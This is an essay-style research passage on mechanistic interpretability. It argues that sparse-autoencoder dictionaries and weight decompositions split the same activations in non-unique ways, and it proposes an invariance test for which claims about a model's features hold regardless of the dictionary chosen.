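The absorbed pair of subcomponents from parameter decomposition is an example. Let p and c be the directions that a matrix reads, and u and w those it writes, and let u pᵀ mean "read p, write u". Then:

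u pᵀ + w cᵀ = u (p − c)ᵀ + (u + w) cᵀ

Both sides are the same matrix, so they give the same output for every possible input, and feeding the matrix more activations can't help anyone choose between them. Someone can prefer the left side because it has a cleaner interpretation or the right side because fewer parts are active on typical text. An experimenter could remove one part and watch the effect, but the two sides divide the matrix into different parts. Other facts, such as how the matrix formed during training, might still favour one side, but one would have to argue that those facts determine what its parts are.

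How much this matters depends on whether the alternatives conflict. Davidson's temperature scales and the two sides of the equation don't, since each can be converted into the other without loss. Dennett thinks rival interpretations of a person can conflict more seriously. They may predict different behaviour, and each may succeed in some cases where the other fails, with its own failures counted as noise. Dictionaries with different reconstruction errors are closer to this case, and so is the absorbed first-letter latent. One analyst can call it a detector of words starting with S that fails on "short", while another can call it an accurate detector of S-words other than "short". Dennett discusses two people who agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors, and concludes that there is no answer to which machine it really is.

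### A test for claims about the model

If some choices between dictionaries have no right answer, an analyst can still look for statements that don't depend on the choice. Joshi and colleagues describe identifiability this way, as a matter of what structure can be recovered invariantly and not of which entities exist. This suggests an invariance test, under which a claim is about the model if it holds in every acceptable dictionary and analysis-relative if it holds in only some. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) addresses a related problem by giving a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent.

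The claim that the model distinguishes base64 from other text does well on the test, because all three dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues compared had latents for base64. The claim that the model has three base64 features fails, because only one of the dictionaries had exactly three.

The test is too strict if it requires a claim to appear in every dictionary. The middle-sized dictionary had a separate latent for base64 strings that contain ordinary text, and the smallest didn't. The strict test would reject this distinction and any other fine distinction missing from the smallest dictionary. A missing latent should instead count as neither support nor contradiction, so that a claim passes if at least one acceptable dictionary supports it and none contradicts it.

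| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The activations distinguish base64 from other text | Passes | Dictionaries of all three sizes support it |
| The activations distinguish base64 strings that contain ordinary text | Passes | A larger dictionary supports it and the smallest abstains |
| The model has three base64 features | Fails | The number changes with dictionary size |
| The model arranges weekdays in a circle | Passes so far | Different latents can cover the same circle |
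| The model has a separate feature for each breed of dog | Fails if some acceptable dictionary builds breeds from shared parts | The dictionaries divide the same activations differently |

Passing is weaker evidence when the dictionaries share a bias. In the mathematical prose example, the best dictionaries at several sizes had no latent for the general property, although we had built that property into the example. Training the same SAE with 100 seeds would not reveal this error. A useful comparison includes methods that fail in different ways, such as probes, SAEs with nested dictionaries and decompositions of the weights. Even then, a claim that passes may be true only of the activations. To support the claim that the model uses a distinction, the acceptable dictionaries also have to agree about the effects of interventions.

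### Who decides what is acceptable?

The test's result depends on which dictionaries the analyst compares. Every claim drawn from a dictionary passes if the analyst accepts only that one, and very few claims pass if the analyst accepts every dictionary, including one with a latent for each token of text. Someone who believes that features are relative could object that the analyst now just chooses the standard for accepting dictionaries instead of choosing the dictionary.

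Judging dictionaries by reconstruction error, the obvious standard, can rule out the correct one. In the synthetic experiment with too few active latents, the correct dictionary had a larger error than the wrong one that training found. A high interpretability score is too easy to achieve to be a good standard, since SAEs with random frozen directions score nearly as high as trained ones.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that whether two dictionaries count as equivalent should depend on what they are used for. Someone who only needs a linear classifier to separate two classes can accept any dictionary related to the right one by a linear transformation and a shift, because these changes keep a straight boundary straight. For steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, finding the right group of directions may be enough. Changing one stored fact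 requires the individual directions.

Joshi and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues (2026) to start from symmetries, which are changes to a model's internal description that leave its behaviour the same. If an explanation changes under such a transformation, the change comes from the interpreter. Joshi and colleagues worry that favouring symmetries people find natural might lead researchers to overlook structure that is important in the model but lacks those symmetries.

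The objection is right that the analyst chooses the standard, but once it is fixed, the analyst can't choose which claims pass. An analyst who decides to accept only dictionaries that explain 90% of the variance may find that a favoured latent is missing from most of them. Stating the standard before examining the latents makes it less tempting to reject dictionaries that lack a favoured latent. It also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Two analysts who disagree about whether the model has a feature for dogs may find that one requires a latent to fire on every dog, while the other only requires the latent's direction to affect the output.

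### Claims of absence and counts

Because a missing latent counts as an abstention, dictionaries alone cannot establish that a model lacks a feature. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for many London boroughs that the model could name. Even if every acceptable dictionary lacked these latents, that would not support the claim that the model has no features for those boroughs.

Other methods can support limited claims of absence. If the activations are identical for two kinds of input, nothing in that layer distinguishes them. If a well-trained linear probe fails to separate them, the layer probably has no single direction that does, although a more complex decoder might still find the distinction. Even these claims can mislead, as Smith's chess example shows. A model with no feature for a rule may still follow the rule, because its behaviour can come from many small mechanisms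 that don't represent the rule explicitly.

This matters for plans to make AI systems safer by listing all their features and checking each one, a strategy that Smith traces to *Toy Models of Superposition*. The strategy requires showing that the model has no dangerous features missing from the list. Finding a latent for deception would be useful evidence, but failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model can't deceive.

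Saying that a model has exactly three base64 features means that it has at least three and that it doesn't have a fourth. We can accept the first claim if it means that the activations separate at least three kinds of base64 text, but not the second, because a larger dictionary might always separate another kind. Minimum counts are safe but not very informative, since a network can distinguish an enormous number of inputs, and few people would call each distinction a feature.

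Some other numbers depend less on the analyst's choices. The plane containing the weekday circle has two dimensions however many latents an SAE uses to cover it. In the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, the number of parts in use hardly changed with the number allowed, whereas the same choice strongly affects SAEs. But the researchers also had to choose the penalties. To treat the number of parts as a fact about the model, they would have to show that it also stays the same when the penalties change.
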